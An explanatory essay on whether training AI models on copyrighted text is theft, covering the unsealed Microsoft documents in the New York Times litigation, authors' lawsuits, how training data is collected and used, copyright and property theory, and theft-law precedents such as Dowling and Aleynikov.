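# Is training AI on copyrighted text theft? The argument, the law, and why no court has decided it

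## What people mean when they call AI training theft

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build large language models, the software behind chatbots like ChatGPT, from enormous amounts of other people's writing, including books, news articles and web pages. Much of that text is under copyright, and the companies had no licence for most of it. Many authors and publishers, and some politicians, say that training AI models on copyrighted text without permission is theft. American judges have begun to rule on whether the training infringes copyright or is a lawful use, but no court has ruled on whether it is theft. In June 2025, a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's training was lawful (Insurance Journal, 2025).

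The best-known recent version of the claim comes from inside Microsoft, which backs OpenAI and sells its models. Brent Hecht, the company's director of applied science and a professor at Northwestern University, wrote in one internal document that AI training was perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history". In another he predicted that millions of people would soon see this use of their work as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". Both phrases became public on 17 September 2026, when a brief in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft was unsealed. The Times, which sued in 2023, shares the brief with the Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis, the owner of CNET and PCMag (Constantin, 2026, *'The largest theft of labor in human history'*). In it the publishers ask Judge Sidney H. Stein, in Manhattan, for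 summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

Much of the press went too far by treating the phrases as a confession. Koebler (2026), in *‘Doom Loop’*, wrote that executives had "admitted" what critics had been saying all along, and Wilkins (2026), in *Microsoft Director Privately Admitted AI Was the "Largest Theft of Labor"*, wrote that top executives had admitted that training required an astonishing theft. Hecht's "astonishing theft" sentence is a forecast about public opinion, and a person can expect others to feel robbed without agreeing that anyone robbed them. The "theft of labor" phrase is much closer to his own judgment. But Hecht is a research scientist, as Constantin points out, and he neither sits on the board nor runs the company. A Microsoft spokesperson, paraphrased by Colliander (2026) in *Microsoftchef internt*, answered that the comments reflect one employee's opinion, are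 not a legal analysis and do not represent the company's position.

The reasoning in the documents is more useful than the label. Koebler quotes two reasons Hecht gave for the forecast, that "almost no one intended" their writing for this use and that nobody pays them for it. Other documents add an economic reason. In one, Microsoft staff wrote that the company's AI content strategy had started a "doom loop", in which a product damages the suppliers it depends on. According to Constantin, Microsoft's own data showed that its Copilot assistant cut click-throughs to news sites by up to 94%. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the threat to publishers as "existential" and the products as "largely substitutive, period".

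Losing readers is different from losing property, though. A newspaper whose visitors now get their news from a chatbot still has its articles but has lost the income they used to bring, and a lawful competitor could cause the same loss. So the doom-loop material supports a complaint about unfair dealing, and it matters to the copyright case, where harm to the market counts, but by itself it does little to show theft. A smaller item is closer to the everyday idea of taking something. Koebler reports a document describing "a hack to get around nytimes paywall", to which Brockman replied "ah, nice".

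Plaintiffs use the word "theft" more freely. In Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026), publishers that together own nearly 400 local and regional newspapers accuse Microsoft and OpenAI of "systematic and willful theft" of hundreds of thousands of articles. The Daily News' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the two companies "simply take the work product" of reporters and editors. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) uses a milder verb, alleging that the defendants "free-ride" on the paper's investment in journalism. Free-riding means benefiting from something without paying for it, which is different from stealing the thing itself.

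### A moral charge, a civil wrong and a crime

"Theft" can carry three different meanings here, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

As a moral charge, "theft" means that the developers wrongly took something that belonged to the writers, as in Hecht's "theft of labor". An act can be theft in this sense even if no statute forbids it, and a court ruling in the developers' favour would not settle the matter. The charge is also wider than copyright, because Hecht's phrase refers to the work of writing rather than the words that copyright protects.

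If "theft" means a civil wrong, the writers can sue for money or a court order to stop. American law has several related civil claims. Copyright infringement is doing something that only the copyright owner may do, such as making copies, without permission or a legal excuse. Conversion is treating someone else's property as one's own. Some states also let victims of theft sue people who received the stolen property.

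People who call AI training theft in the criminal sense mean that a prosecutor could charge the developers. The traditional offence is larceny, which is taking and carrying away another person's goods with the intent to deprive the owner of them permanently. Senators raised the possibility of prosecution at a hearing in July 2025.

These meanings blur together most visibly in the authors' lawsuits. John Carreyrou, the journalist who wrote *Bad Blood*, is suing Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Perplexity, Apple and NVIDIA in federal court in California, through his company Cambronne Inc. and together with other writers. The court has split off the claims against OpenAI for transfer to other litigation. Cambronne Inc.'s *Amended Complaint* (2026) describes a "deliberate act of theft that constitutes copyright infringement". Despite the word "theft", the writers' legal claim is for copyright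 infringement. They sue under the Copyright Act, call the conduct "classic copyright infringement", and ask for the remedies the Act provides.

There are good practical reasons for that choice. Writers can't prosecute anyone for larceny, because only the state can. The Copyright Act also offers statutory damages, which are sums per work that the law sets in advance, so owners need not prove what they lost. The maximum is $150,000 for each work infringed willfully, meaning in knowing breach of a legal duty. The Cambronne plaintiffs compare that figure with the class-action settlement with Anthropic, which may pay about $3,000 a work before lawyers' fees, or 2% of the maximum. They are suing individually to avoid such a settlement.

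Calling the training theft can still help the plaintiffs in court. The cap on statutory damages is $30,000 a work, but far higher if the infringement was willful, so plaintiffs have reason to persuade a jury that the defendants knew they were doing wrong. The Cambronne plaintiffs allege that employees across the industry warned against using what some of them called "illegal pirated websites". The Times can use Hecht's phrases in the same way, and Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the publishers, argues that the unsealed evidence shows OpenAI and Microsoft realised they were doing wrong. Hecht's words are weak support for that, because someone can know that writers will be angry without knowing that the law forbids the conduct.

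Most other plaintiffs have also alleged infringement rather than theft. The Authors Guild (2026), a writers' organisation suing alongside individual authors, asked Judge Stein on 4 September 2026 to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed the authors' copyrights by pirating their books and copying them for training. A few suits filed in California in 2023 did plead larceny.

### How text reaches a model

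Whether anyone took anything depends on what physically happens to a book or an article on its way into a model.

Developers get training text by downloading web pages in bulk with automated programs called crawlers, licensing archives, buying and scanning printed books, and reusing collections that other people have assembled. The most contentious source is the shadow library, a website or file collection offering unauthorised copies of books and papers. The Cambronne plaintiffs allege that the practice dates to 2018, when an OpenAI employee downloaded books from one such site, Library Genesis, and turned them into two datasets used to train GPT-3. EleutherAI, a research collective that wanted to replicate GPT-3, then released a public dataset called The Pile. It included Books3, a set of about 200,000 books from another pirate source, and the plaintiffs say several of the defendants used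 it.

Next the developer stores and prepares the text. Engineers remove menus and advertisements, discard duplicates and filter out poor material, and each pass can write a new copy to disk. The Cambronne plaintiffs therefore count at least two infringements for every book, one when the developer downloads it and another when it copies the book again in preparation and training.

Software then cuts the text into tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or a piece of one. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, so a novel becomes a long list of integers. Only the format changes, because anyone with the vocabulary can turn the list back into the novel.

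The last stage is the training itself. A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a run of tokens, the function assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the text reads "the cat sat on the mat" and the model, having reached "the" for the second time, gives "mat" a probability p of 0.10. The training program scores the error with a quantity called the loss:

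L = −ln(p)

Here that is about 2.30. The program then works out, for each weight w, whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the loss, and moves it a small step in that direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. If "mat" now gets a probability of 0.12, the loss has fallen to about 2.12. The program repeats this across trillions of tokens, handling many at a time, and the weights gradually come to reflect regularities of spelling, grammar, fact and style.

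After training, the developer keeps the model's weights, which work without the training text, so deleting every book would not affect the model. But the text does influence the weights, and a model can sometimes retain a passage closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. People who think of theft as carrying something off will find that obtaining and storing the books looks much more like theft than adjusting the weights does. People who object mainly to the use of writers' work to build a rival product will see adjusting the weights as closer to theft.

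### The legal background

In the United States, copyright arises as soon as an author records an original work in a lasting form, a step called fixation. It covers the author's expression, meaning the particular words and their arrangement, but not the ideas or facts expressed. A newspaper can therefore own its report of an earthquake, but not the fact that the earthquake happened.

A copyright owner's main exclusive rights are to copy the work, adapt it, distribute copies, and perform or display it in public. These rights don't include reading the work, learning from it, or "training" on it. Lawyers on both sides therefore argue mostly about copies, because a developer that has to duplicate a book to train on it has done something those rights cover, whatever one thinks of the training.

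Fair use is the rule that some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work are lawful. Judges decide whether a use qualifies by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original.

In a civil case, one party sues another, usually for money or a court order, and wins by showing that its claim is more likely true than not. Only the government can bring a criminal case, and it must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The penalties can include prison. Copyright infringement is ordinarily a civil matter, but some willful infringement, such as copying for commercial gain, is also a federal crime.

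Copyright is federal law, while theft is mostly a matter of state law, and each state has its own statute and definitions. Congress has also passed some theft laws. Under a rule called preemption, federal law displaces state law, and here it blocks state claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. Someone who wants a court to hold that training is theft must therefore prove the facts and also find a theft law that copyright law has not displaced.

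### The argument in four premises

Behind the slogans there is an argument, which campaigners seldom write out in full:

1. Written expression is property.
2. Training an AI model on a text takes that property.
3. The taking was unauthorised.
4. An unauthorised taking of property, done knowingly, is theft.

Conclusion: knowingly training AI models on copyrighted text without permission is theft.

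The conclusion follows only if the words, especially "take", keep the same meaning throughout. People can easily agree that training takes expression if taking includes copying, and that knowingly taking people's property is theft if they picture a thief who leaves the owner without it. But these two claims support the conclusion only if copying is the kind of taking that theft involves. The traditional definition of larceny, which requires intent to deprive the owner permanently, suggests that it isn't, though modern theft statutes vary.

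Developers put little effort into denying that expression is property. Some of them pay for it, as OpenAI does through its content partnership with the Washington Post, though a company can also take a licence for convenience or to avoid a dispute, so doing so doesn't concede that expression is property. Developers do contest the idea that a model takes the books themselves. Microsoft told Judge Stein that an expert had found 24 responses matching book text in 8.2 million Copilot conversations, or 0.00029%, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*. That figure measures how often Copilot emits such text in ordinary use. It is a poor guide to how much of a book the weights retain, because most of those conversations presumably had nothing to do with the books in the case, and it has no bearing on the copies Microsoft or OpenAI made beforehand.

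Developers fight hardest against the premise that the taking was unauthorised. On 4 September 2026 Microsoft asked the court for judgment on the ground that training on books and news articles is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. OpenAI relies on the same doctrine. Fair use matters only when the owner has not given permission, so a developer can admit that nobody asked the writers and still argue that the law allowed the copying.

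"Unauthorised" can therefore mean two things. If it means without the owner's consent, the premise is true of most of the disputed text. If it means with neither consent nor legal permission, the premise is false when the training is fair use. The moral charge needs only the first meaning. A legal charge of theft very probably needs the second, since it would be odd for one body of law to permit an act that another punishes as stealing.

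Some developers have also argued that they had consent. Mustafa Suleyman, soon after taking over Microsoft's AI division in 2024, told CNBC that material on the open web had in effect been "freeware" since the 1990s under a social contract, TechSpot reported. He also called this fair use, which confuses a defence that needs no permission with the claim that owners chose to give their work away. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI points to a more concrete mechanism, tools that let organisations state their preferences about its crawlers. Relying on these tools treats silence as permission. That is some answer to a publisher that knew of the tools and left its pages open, but not to a novelist whose book reached a training set through a shadow library, where the person who posted the copy had no right to offer it.

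## Whether written expression is property

Developers seldom dispute that written expression is property, and they are right not to. But this is true in a narrower sense than campaigners tend to assume, because authors don't own everything on the page just because they wrote it down.

### What the Copyright Act protects

Section 102(a) of the Copyright Act of 1976, whose official text is in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, protects "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression". The medium may be one "now known or later developed", provided that people can perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate the work from it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". The subsection lists eight categories of works, starting with literary works.

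Under subsection (b), protection for a work never covers "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery ...".

Copyright does not depend on the medium in which a work is recorded. In a report printed below the statute on govinfo, the House committee behind the 1976 Act explained that a work can be fixed in words, numbers, sounds, punched cards or any other stable form. So a developer who converts a novel to token numbers and saves them to disk has still made a copy of the novel. The committee excluded only fleeting reproductions, such as an image on a screen or text held momentarily in a computer's memory. A story told aloud and never recorded gets no federal copyright, though state law may protect it.

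The committee also distinguished the work from the objects that carry it. In its terms, a book is a kind of copy, and the "literary work" is what the author composed. The Supreme Court held as early as 1852 that a man who bought the copperplate of a map at a forced sale had not bought the copyright in the map. The distinction matters for the theft claim because shoplifting a paperback takes the shop's property without affecting the novelist's copyright, while photocopying a borrowed paperback infringes the copyright without taking an object from anyone.

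### One paragraph of a novel

Suppose a novelist publishes this paragraph, set in Messina, the Sicilian city that an earthquake destroyed in 1908:

> The lamp went first, then the wall behind it, and then, with no more fuss than a woman putting down her shopping, the whole street. It was twenty past five in the morning, three days after Christmas. Nunzia Costa had got up to steal her brother's boat fare, and she was the only person outside who was dressed.

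The wording belongs to the novelist, and anyone who publishes a copy, a translation or a slightly altered version of it needs permission or a legal excuse.

The date and hour of the earthquake are facts, and anyone can use them, even if the novelist spent a year in the archives to find them. Hard work alone doesn't earn a copyright. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in its alphabetical list of subscribers because the list lacked even a little creativity. Only a little is required, though, and in 2025 a federal judge found that the short legal summaries called headnotes could have enough.

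It is harder to say whether a plot is an idea or expression. "A woman's theft saves her life" is an idea, and another novelist is free to use it. But if that novelist follows Nunzia's story scene by scene for three hundred pages, with the brother, the boat and the same ending, a court could well find that the second book has copied expression without repeating a sentence. In 1930 Judge Learned Hand ruled that a film about feuding Jewish and Irish families did not infringe a play with a similar premise. He reasoned that any play can be described in more and more general terms, until the description is too general for anyone to own. He wrote of the point where that happens, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

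The voice, here a habit of describing disaster as if it were housework, is free for others to imitate. Language models challenge this part of the law more than any other. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) includes a passage that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*. The style is instantly recognisable, but the passage appears nowhere in the novel, so it would typically not infringe under the ordinary test, which looks for "substantial similarity" to protected elements. Critics object that style is often what readers pay for, so a machine that supplies it on demand can displace a writer without copying a line. Defenders answer that a right over style would give individual authors control over too broad a range of creative work, and that no court could define its limits.

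The economists Liang and Lu propose a different test. Let C be all the works in the training set and g(C) everything a system trained on them could produce. An output infringes a work c if it belongs to g(C) but not to g(C∖{c}), meaning that the system could not have produced it without c. This test comes closer than copyright does to what many writers feel they have lost. But if truly unusual works are rare enough, the share of outputs that infringe shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, because almost every output could have been produced without any particular book. The test would therefore mostly protect writers whose work resembles nobody else's. It is also only a proposal, and under present law imitating a writer's voice takes nothing that the writer owns.

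### Natural right or statutory grant

British booksellers fought the first disputes over why writers should own their wording. The Statute of Anne, passed in 1710, gave authors the exclusive right to print a new book for fourteen years, and for fourteen more if they were still alive. After the term on James Thomson's poem *The Seasons* ran out, a printer named Robert Taylor reissued it, and Andrew Millar, the bookseller who had bought Thomson's rights, sued. In *Millar v. Taylor* (1769), the Court of King's Bench sided with Millar. Lord Mansfield held that authors had a perpetual right at common law, the law that judges develop case by case, because it was just that they should profit from their own ingenuity and labour. Justice Yates dissented, arguing that writers have full control of an unpublished manuscript but give up that control when they publish it.

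The House of Lords rejected perpetual copyright five years later, in *Donaldson v. Becket* (1774), a case about the same poem. Historians still argue over whether the judges who advised the Lords thought the right had never existed or that the statute had ended it. Either way, an author's rights after publication lasted only as long as Parliament provided.

The American dispute began between two of the Supreme Court's own reporters. Henry Wheaton had compiled reports of the Court's decisions, and his successor, Richard Peters, republished the material in a cheaper condensed edition. Wheaton claimed both a common-law and a statutory right. In *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834), a majority of the justices rejected the common-law claim. They held that an author could stop others from printing an unpublished manuscript, but after publication had only the rights Congress granted, and only by following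 the formalities Congress required.

The Constitution empowers Congress to promote learning by "securing for limited Times to Authors and Inventors the exclusive Right" to their work. Wheaton's side argued that "securing" a right implies that it already exists. Justice McLean replied that the clause also covers inventors, and nobody supposed that inventors had a perpetual right at common law.

McLean accepted that a writer deserves the fruits of his labour as much as anyone, but answered that the writer gets them by selling the manuscript or the first printing. His answer exposes the weak point in the best-known philosophical argument for owning expression, usually drawn from John Locke. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke argued that people own their bodies and therefore their labour, and that someone who mixes labour with an unowned thing, say by gathering acorns from a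 common, makes it their own, so long as enough and as good remains for others. Writing seems to fit this argument better than gathering acorns does, because a novelist works with a language that belongs to everybody and leaves all of it for others to use.

But Locke's premise most easily explains why nobody may take the author's manuscript. It takes a further step to show that the author may control what other people do with their own paper and labour. The argument would also give people rights in the facts they dig out of an archive, since that takes labour too, but copyright does not protect facts. Locke seems not to have thought that his premise led to perpetual rights in books. In a memorandum on printing in the 1690s, he suggested that these rights should end fifty or seventy years after the author's death.

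The choice between these theories affects how much a fair use ruling can settle. If copyright is only what Congress grants, a developer whose copying is fair use has taken nothing the author ever had, because Congress wrote fair use into the grant. But if authors have a right that comes before the statute, they can still have a grievance when Congress permits the copying. *Wheaton* rules out the second view in federal law, but it remains open as a moral position, and many of the writers who say "theft" seem to hold it.

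### How far copyright behaves like property

A copyright has many of the features of other property. An author can sell it, leave it in a will, or license the film rights to one company and the German translation to another. In *Jim Olive Photography v. University of Houston System*, a Texas case about a photograph, Justice Busby gave the owner's power to transfer a copyright and to exclude others among his reasons for treating it as property protected by the Constitution. He also cited a 1984 Supreme Court decision on trade secrets, in which the justices borrowed William Blackstone's eighteenth-century phrase about the products of "labour and invention". Judges have long called copyright property. In 1932 the Supreme Court let Georgia tax copyright royalties on the ground that copyrights are private property, even though the federal government grants them.

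On the other hand, copyright usually expires seventy years after the author dies, while ownership of a house does not expire. Copyright also has exceptions, the broadest of which is fair use. And any number of people can read the same novel at once without leaving less of it for others, which is why economists call it nonrival.

Copyright's expiry date and exceptions are weak reasons to deny that it is property, since leases also expire and a landowner may have to allow a public footpath. A more important difference is that a text is nonrival, meaning that many people can have it at once. The law of goods developed around things like coats, which one person can have only if another goes without. Nonrivalry is a good reason to doubt that copying deprives authors of what they own, but it gives little reason to deny that they own something.

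### When a state does the copying

American courts have had to face that doubt in cases about the constitutional rule that government must pay when it takes private property for public use. Copyright owners turn to this rule mainly because states have sovereign immunity, which blocks most suits for damages that they haven't agreed to face. In the opinion piece *Stop the States' Copyright Plunder*, the law professor Mossoff gives the example of a photographer who can sue Harvard for posting a picture without permission and win, but can't do the same to the University of Texas.

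The U.S. Supreme Court case *Allen v. Cooper* (2020) arose from Frederick Allen's footage of the recovery of Blackbeard's ship, the *Queen Anne's Revenge*, which he filmed off North Carolina for more than a decade. The state put some of the footage online and paid him $15,000 to settle. Allen alleged that it then posted five more videos and printed one of his photographs in a newsletter. He relied on a 1990 act in which Congress had tried to strip states of immunity in copyright cases, but the Court held that Congress had lacked the power to do so.

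Justice Kagan wrote that "Copyrights are a form of property" as one step in an argument about when infringement by a state violates the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from depriving people of property without due process of law. People quote the sentence to show that the matter is closed. She concluded that infringement sometimes violates the amendment, but not when it is merely careless or when the state offers an adequate remedy. According to Wasserman's *Opinion analysis*, Justice Thomas regarded it as still open whether copyrights are property under the Due Process Clause. Justice Breyer, who agreed with the result only because precedent required it, thought that states should pay for "what they plundered".

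Jim Olive, a Houston photographer, brought a takings claim against the University of Houston. He alleged that in 2012 it had put his aerial picture of the city on its business school's web pages without asking. The university removed the picture when he complained but never paid him. Justice Devine's opinion for the Texas Supreme Court, *Jim Olive Photography v. University of Houston System* (2021), assumed without deciding that a copyright is property under the takings clauses, since scholars disagree. The court ruled against Olive because it found no taking.

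Olive's best argument was an analogy to a 2015 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal government took property when it required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. Each raisin belonged to the grower, Olive said, and each reproduction of the photograph belonged to him. Devine answered that property is a bundle of rights over a thing, not the thing itself. A grower who surrenders raisins can no longer eat, sell or withhold them, but Olive could still display his photograph, license it, sell the copyright and get a court order against anyone who copied it, including university officials. The university had therefore violated his rights without acquiring them. Devine concluded that infringement does not amount to the "theft" or "conversion" of the owner's exclusive rights, words he took from *Dowling v. United States*, a 1985 criminal case.

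Five days later the U.S. Supreme Court gave Olive a better argument. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* it held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms for limited periods, although the farmers kept their land and could go on farming it. Jim Olive Photography's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2021), a request for review, relied on the case to argue that appropriating the right to exclude is a taking even if the owner keeps the other property rights. In the state's reply, *Brief in Opposition*, Paxton, Webster and colleagues argued that California had given organisers a legal right to enter, whereas nobody had given the university a right to use the picture, so it had at most trespassed. The distinction is sound, because a trespasser leaves the owner's right to exclude intact, which is why the owner can still enforce it.

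The ruling is narrow, however. Olive argued only that infringement is automatically a taking, so the court left open whether copying that destroyed most of a copyright's value might be one. Busby added that the Texas constitution also requires payment for property that the state has "damaged" or "applied" to public use. He raised the hypothetical of a state university that gave unauthorised copies of a textbook to students across Texas. If training on books ever ruined the market for them, a writer's position would be closer to that textbook publisher's than to Olive's.

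Allen kept litigating, and his lawyers described a "concerted campaign of intentional piracy to steal Allen's property". A federal trial judge reopened his case in 2021. In 2024 the judge dismissed the revived takings claims because of the state's immunity but let a copyright claim proceed. King (2026), in *Allen v. Stein*, wrote for a federal appeals court that the case should never have been reopened. That ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the state had taken anything.

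### What the word "property" settles

The first premise of the theft claim holds if it means that the copyright in an author's expression is property. That rules out the reply that writers own nothing and so cannot be robbed. But copyright doesn't cover the facts in a newspaper's archive, a novelist's style or the labour that Hecht had in mind, so a campaigner who says developers stole those things has to make a moral case that doesn't rely on copyright.

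Not every wrong done to property is theft, either. If a stranger camps in someone's garden for a week, the owner can have him removed and perhaps recover damages, but few people would say he stole the garden. Both the Texas ruling and the state's reply in *Jim Olive* treat infringement as closer to trespass than to theft. But that dispute was about compensation, and nobody had to show that the university meant to steal, so a court hearing a theft charge would not be bound to agree. It would start from the theft statute, where "property" need not mean what it means in a tax case or a will.

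## What the law of theft requires

English judges developed the offence of larceny, and the American states inherited it. A person commits it by taking and carrying away someone else's goods without consent, with the intent to deprive the owner of them permanently. A Government of Canada (1977) paper on theft and fraud lists much the same elements for the old English offence, including that the thief must have the intent when taking the goods. The prosecutor has to prove every element to convict.

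Taking something means getting control of it from whoever had it. Moving it a few inches is enough to count as carrying it away. The goods must be movable, so at common law nobody could steal a field or a debt. An honest belief that one has a right to the thing, known as a claim of right, defeats the charge. So does an intention to give it back. A teenager who takes a car for the evening and means to return it has not committed larceny, though most states punish joyriding separately.

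Copying a text fits this offence badly because the copier carries nothing away and does not want the owner to lose the text. When a crawler copies a newspaper article, the newspaper's server keeps its file and sends data that the developer's machine uses to write a matching file on a disk the developer owns. A developer that plans to crawl the site again needs the newspaper to keep its articles.

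A writer can reply that they lost something else, such as exclusive control over the text or the licence fee that the developer should have paid. But an author whose copyright is infringed, as Jim Olive's was in his photograph, keeps the right to exclude others and loses some of its practical benefit. The unpaid fee is money the writer never had. Courts regularly award damages for that kind of loss, but under copyright law.

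### Modern theft statutes

Larceny did not cover a clerk who pocketed money that customers had handed him for his employer, or a swindler who tricked an owner into signing over a horse. Legislatures filled these gaps with new offences such as embezzlement and false pretences. In the twentieth century, many legislatures merged them with larceny into a single crime called theft.

The merged crime is much broader. Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, a thief need only exercise unlawful control over movable property, not carry it off. Property means anything of value, including intangible things. Depriving an owner includes keeping the property so long that most of its economic value goes to someone else. But the thief must still aim to deprive the owner, and when someone copies a file, the owner normally still has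 it.

The wording of England's Theft Act 1968 goes further. Its definition of property, which Alberta's appeal judges quoted in *R v Offley* in 1986, includes "things in action and other intangible property". A copyright is a thing in action, meaning a right that its holder can enforce only by going to court. Under the Act a person appropriates property by assuming an owner's rights over it, and making copies is one of the copyright owner's rights. So an English prosecutor could plausibly show both property and appropriation. But the charge would probably fail on intent, because the Act requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently. The Act extends that intention to people who treat a thing as their own to dispose of, but a copier does not dispose of anyone's copyright.

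New York is different again. There, an intent to "appropriate" property will do instead of an intent to deprive.

### The neighbouring wrongs

Conversion is the civil claim closest to theft, and it is easier to prove because the defendant need not be dishonest. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle in good faith has still converted it. Courts long confined the claim to tangible things, but New York's highest court extended it to electronic records in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007). In *Thyroff*, according to Judge Fahey's 2018 opinion from the same court in *The People &c. v. Sergey Aleynikov*, an insurance company had repossessed the computer system it leased to an agent and shut him out of his customer files. The agent had lost his data, but a writer whose book a developer copies still has the book, so *Thyroff* helps writers less than its broad language suggests.

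Fraud means obtaining money or property by deception. Trade-secret theft means misappropriating information whose value depends on its owner keeping it secret, and Congress made it a federal crime in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. According to the law firm MBHB, a federal appeals court has described that statute as a response to a Supreme Court decision that left intangible property outside the older stolen-goods law. A published novel is not a secret, though an unpublished manuscript might be.

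Civil liability for copyright infringement does not depend on whether anything moved, whether anyone lied or whether the defendant knew that the copying was wrongful.

### Dowling and the bootleg Elvis records

The closest American precedent on whether copyright infringement is theft is the Supreme Court's *Dowling v. United States* (1985). Around 1976, Paul Dowling began making and selling records of Elvis Presley performances that nobody had released commercially. He and his partner, William Theaker, used studio outtakes, film soundtracks, and tapes of concerts and television appearances. They sent out at least 50,000 catalogues and flyers, and Dowling was mailing several hundred packages a week. They never paid the owners of the songs' copyrights or got their permission.

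In 1979 Theaker suspected that the FBI was investigating, and he began shipping large quantities of albums to Maryland by truck. This exposed the pair to prosecution under the National Stolen Property Act of 1934, which punishes anyone who moves goods worth $5,000 or more across state lines knowing them to be "stolen, converted or taken by fraud". A trial judge convicted Dowling on eight counts under the Act, nine counts of copyright infringement, and others for conspiracy and mail fraud. Dowling did not appeal against the infringement convictions, but he argued that his records were not stolen. The government accepted that he had obtained the vinyl honestly, but argued that using the songs without permission had made the records stolen goods.

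Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for six justices, rejected the theory. The Act applies to a person who transports goods knowing "the same" to be stolen, and he read those words to require a physical match between what the thief took and what the defendant shipped. Lower courts had applied the Act to counterfeit tickets printed on stolen blanks and to stolen maps valued for what they showed about oil deposits, but in each case someone had taken a physical object.

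Blackmun reasoned that an infringer differs from a thief because he gains no physical control over the copyright and does not "wholly deprive its owner of its use". A copyright is a set of limited rights with exceptions such as fair use, and the Copyright Act has its own word, "infringer", for a person who violates those rights.

The rest of the opinion is about what Congress intended. The 1934 Act grew out of a 1919 law against car thieves who escaped local police by driving over a state line. Congress didn't need a law like that to protect copyright owners, because it can legislate on copyright directly. It had been slow to make infringement a serious crime, and didn't make large-scale record and film piracy a felony until 1982. Blackmun found it implausible that Congress had meant, all along, to expose any infringer with a big enough shipment to ten years in prison. The government conceded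 at the hearing that its theory could cover *The Nation*, a magazine that had printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs. The theory would also have covered people who shipped goods that infringed a patent, though Congress had never made patent infringement a crime.

Justice Lewis Powell dissented, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Byron White. He agreed that a copyright is unlike a car, but thought the difference didn't matter because the statute draws no line between tangible and intangible property. In his view, the rights to publish, copy and distribute are almost everything a copyright owner has, and Dowling had taken them. The Court had already read "stolen" more broadly than larceny in another case, and had said that conversion can include the misuse of property. Powell also thought that the partners knew the risk. A former employee had testified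 that they were wary of very large orders because shipping more than $5,000 worth of records could bring a stolen-property charge.

Powell's reading of "converted" is persuasive, since conversion had never depended on an intent to keep the property permanently. His reading of "the same" is weaker. He points out that courts had applied the Act to goods that changed form after the theft, but this does not help his argument when nobody stole any goods.

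*Dowling* is a narrower decision than people often suggest when they cite it to show that infringement is not theft. The justices interpreted one federal statute and applied the rule that judges should resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Blackmun wrote that interference with copyright "does not easily equate with theft, conversion, or fraud", which falls short of saying that it never could, and he did not deny that copyrights are property. *Interstate Transportation Of Stolen Property*, a U.S. Department of Justice note for prosecutors, describes the holding as one about what Congress intended this section to do. Congress could change the section, and states can define theft more broadly, subject to federal preemption. In the later software-piracy case *United States v. LaMacchia*, the government argued that *Dowling* held only that infringement is not a physical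 taking, according to Digital Law Online's *U.S. v. LaMacchia*.

In a footnote, Blackmun left open a question closer to the facts of AI training. The government had argued, as a fallback, that some source tapes had left the RCA record company's archives without permission, so the albums were copies of stolen tapes. Blackmun declined to decide the point, partly because the indictment had not alleged it and partly because nobody had proved what the tapes were worth. A federal appeals court had accepted a similar argument in 1966, in a case about photocopies of a drug company's secret papers. Some books in a shadow library may have a comparable history, if the uploader stole the printed copy or an advance file. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that a copy is "the same" as its original.

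### Secrets, source code and an exam paper

Two years after *Dowling*, Justice White, who had joined the dissent in that case, wrote for the Court in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987). R. Foster Winans co-wrote "Heard on the Street", a *Wall Street Journal* column that could move share prices. He told two stockbrokers in advance what some 27 columns would contain, and trades based on his tips made about $690,000 in four months. The justices split evenly on the securities charges but unanimously upheld the mail and wire fraud convictions. The Court held that the contents and timing of the column were the newspaper's property before publication, even though they were intangible.

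So words can be property in a federal criminal case. But the *Journal*'s property in *Carpenter* was the exclusive use of information it had not yet released, and most of the text in training sets was already public. The crime was also fraud, because Winans kept pretending to guard the paper's secrets while he sold them, and told his editors about other leaks. A developer that lied to get an unpublished manuscript would be in a somewhat similar position, but one that crawled public pages would not. Some scholars think even Winans's conviction went too far. Coffee (1988) objected in *Hush!* that the Court had in effect equated leaking a trade secret with embezzlement, and he called its view of information as property historically unsound.

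*United States v. Aleynikov* tested both lines of authority on source code. In 2009, on his last day as a programmer at Goldman Sachs before joining a Chicago start-up, Sergey Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of the bank's secret trading software to a server in Germany. A jury convicted him under the National Stolen Property Act and the Economic Espionage Act, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison. An appeals court reversed both convictions in 2012. Chief Judge Jacobs (2012) held that the software was not "goods" under the stolen-property law and that Aleynikov's conduct fell outside the Economic Espionage Act's trade-secret provision as then worded. Congress amended that provision later that year.

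The judges in Aleynikov's case held that the Act covers only the theft of physical things, and that Aleynikov had neither taken anything physical nor prevented Goldman from using its software. They still treated the code as intangible property and called the copying theft. Techdirt's *Court Says That Copying Code Is Not Really Theft Under The Law* reported the decision as a holding that code is not property, although a passage it quotes refers to "Aleynikov's theft of computer code".

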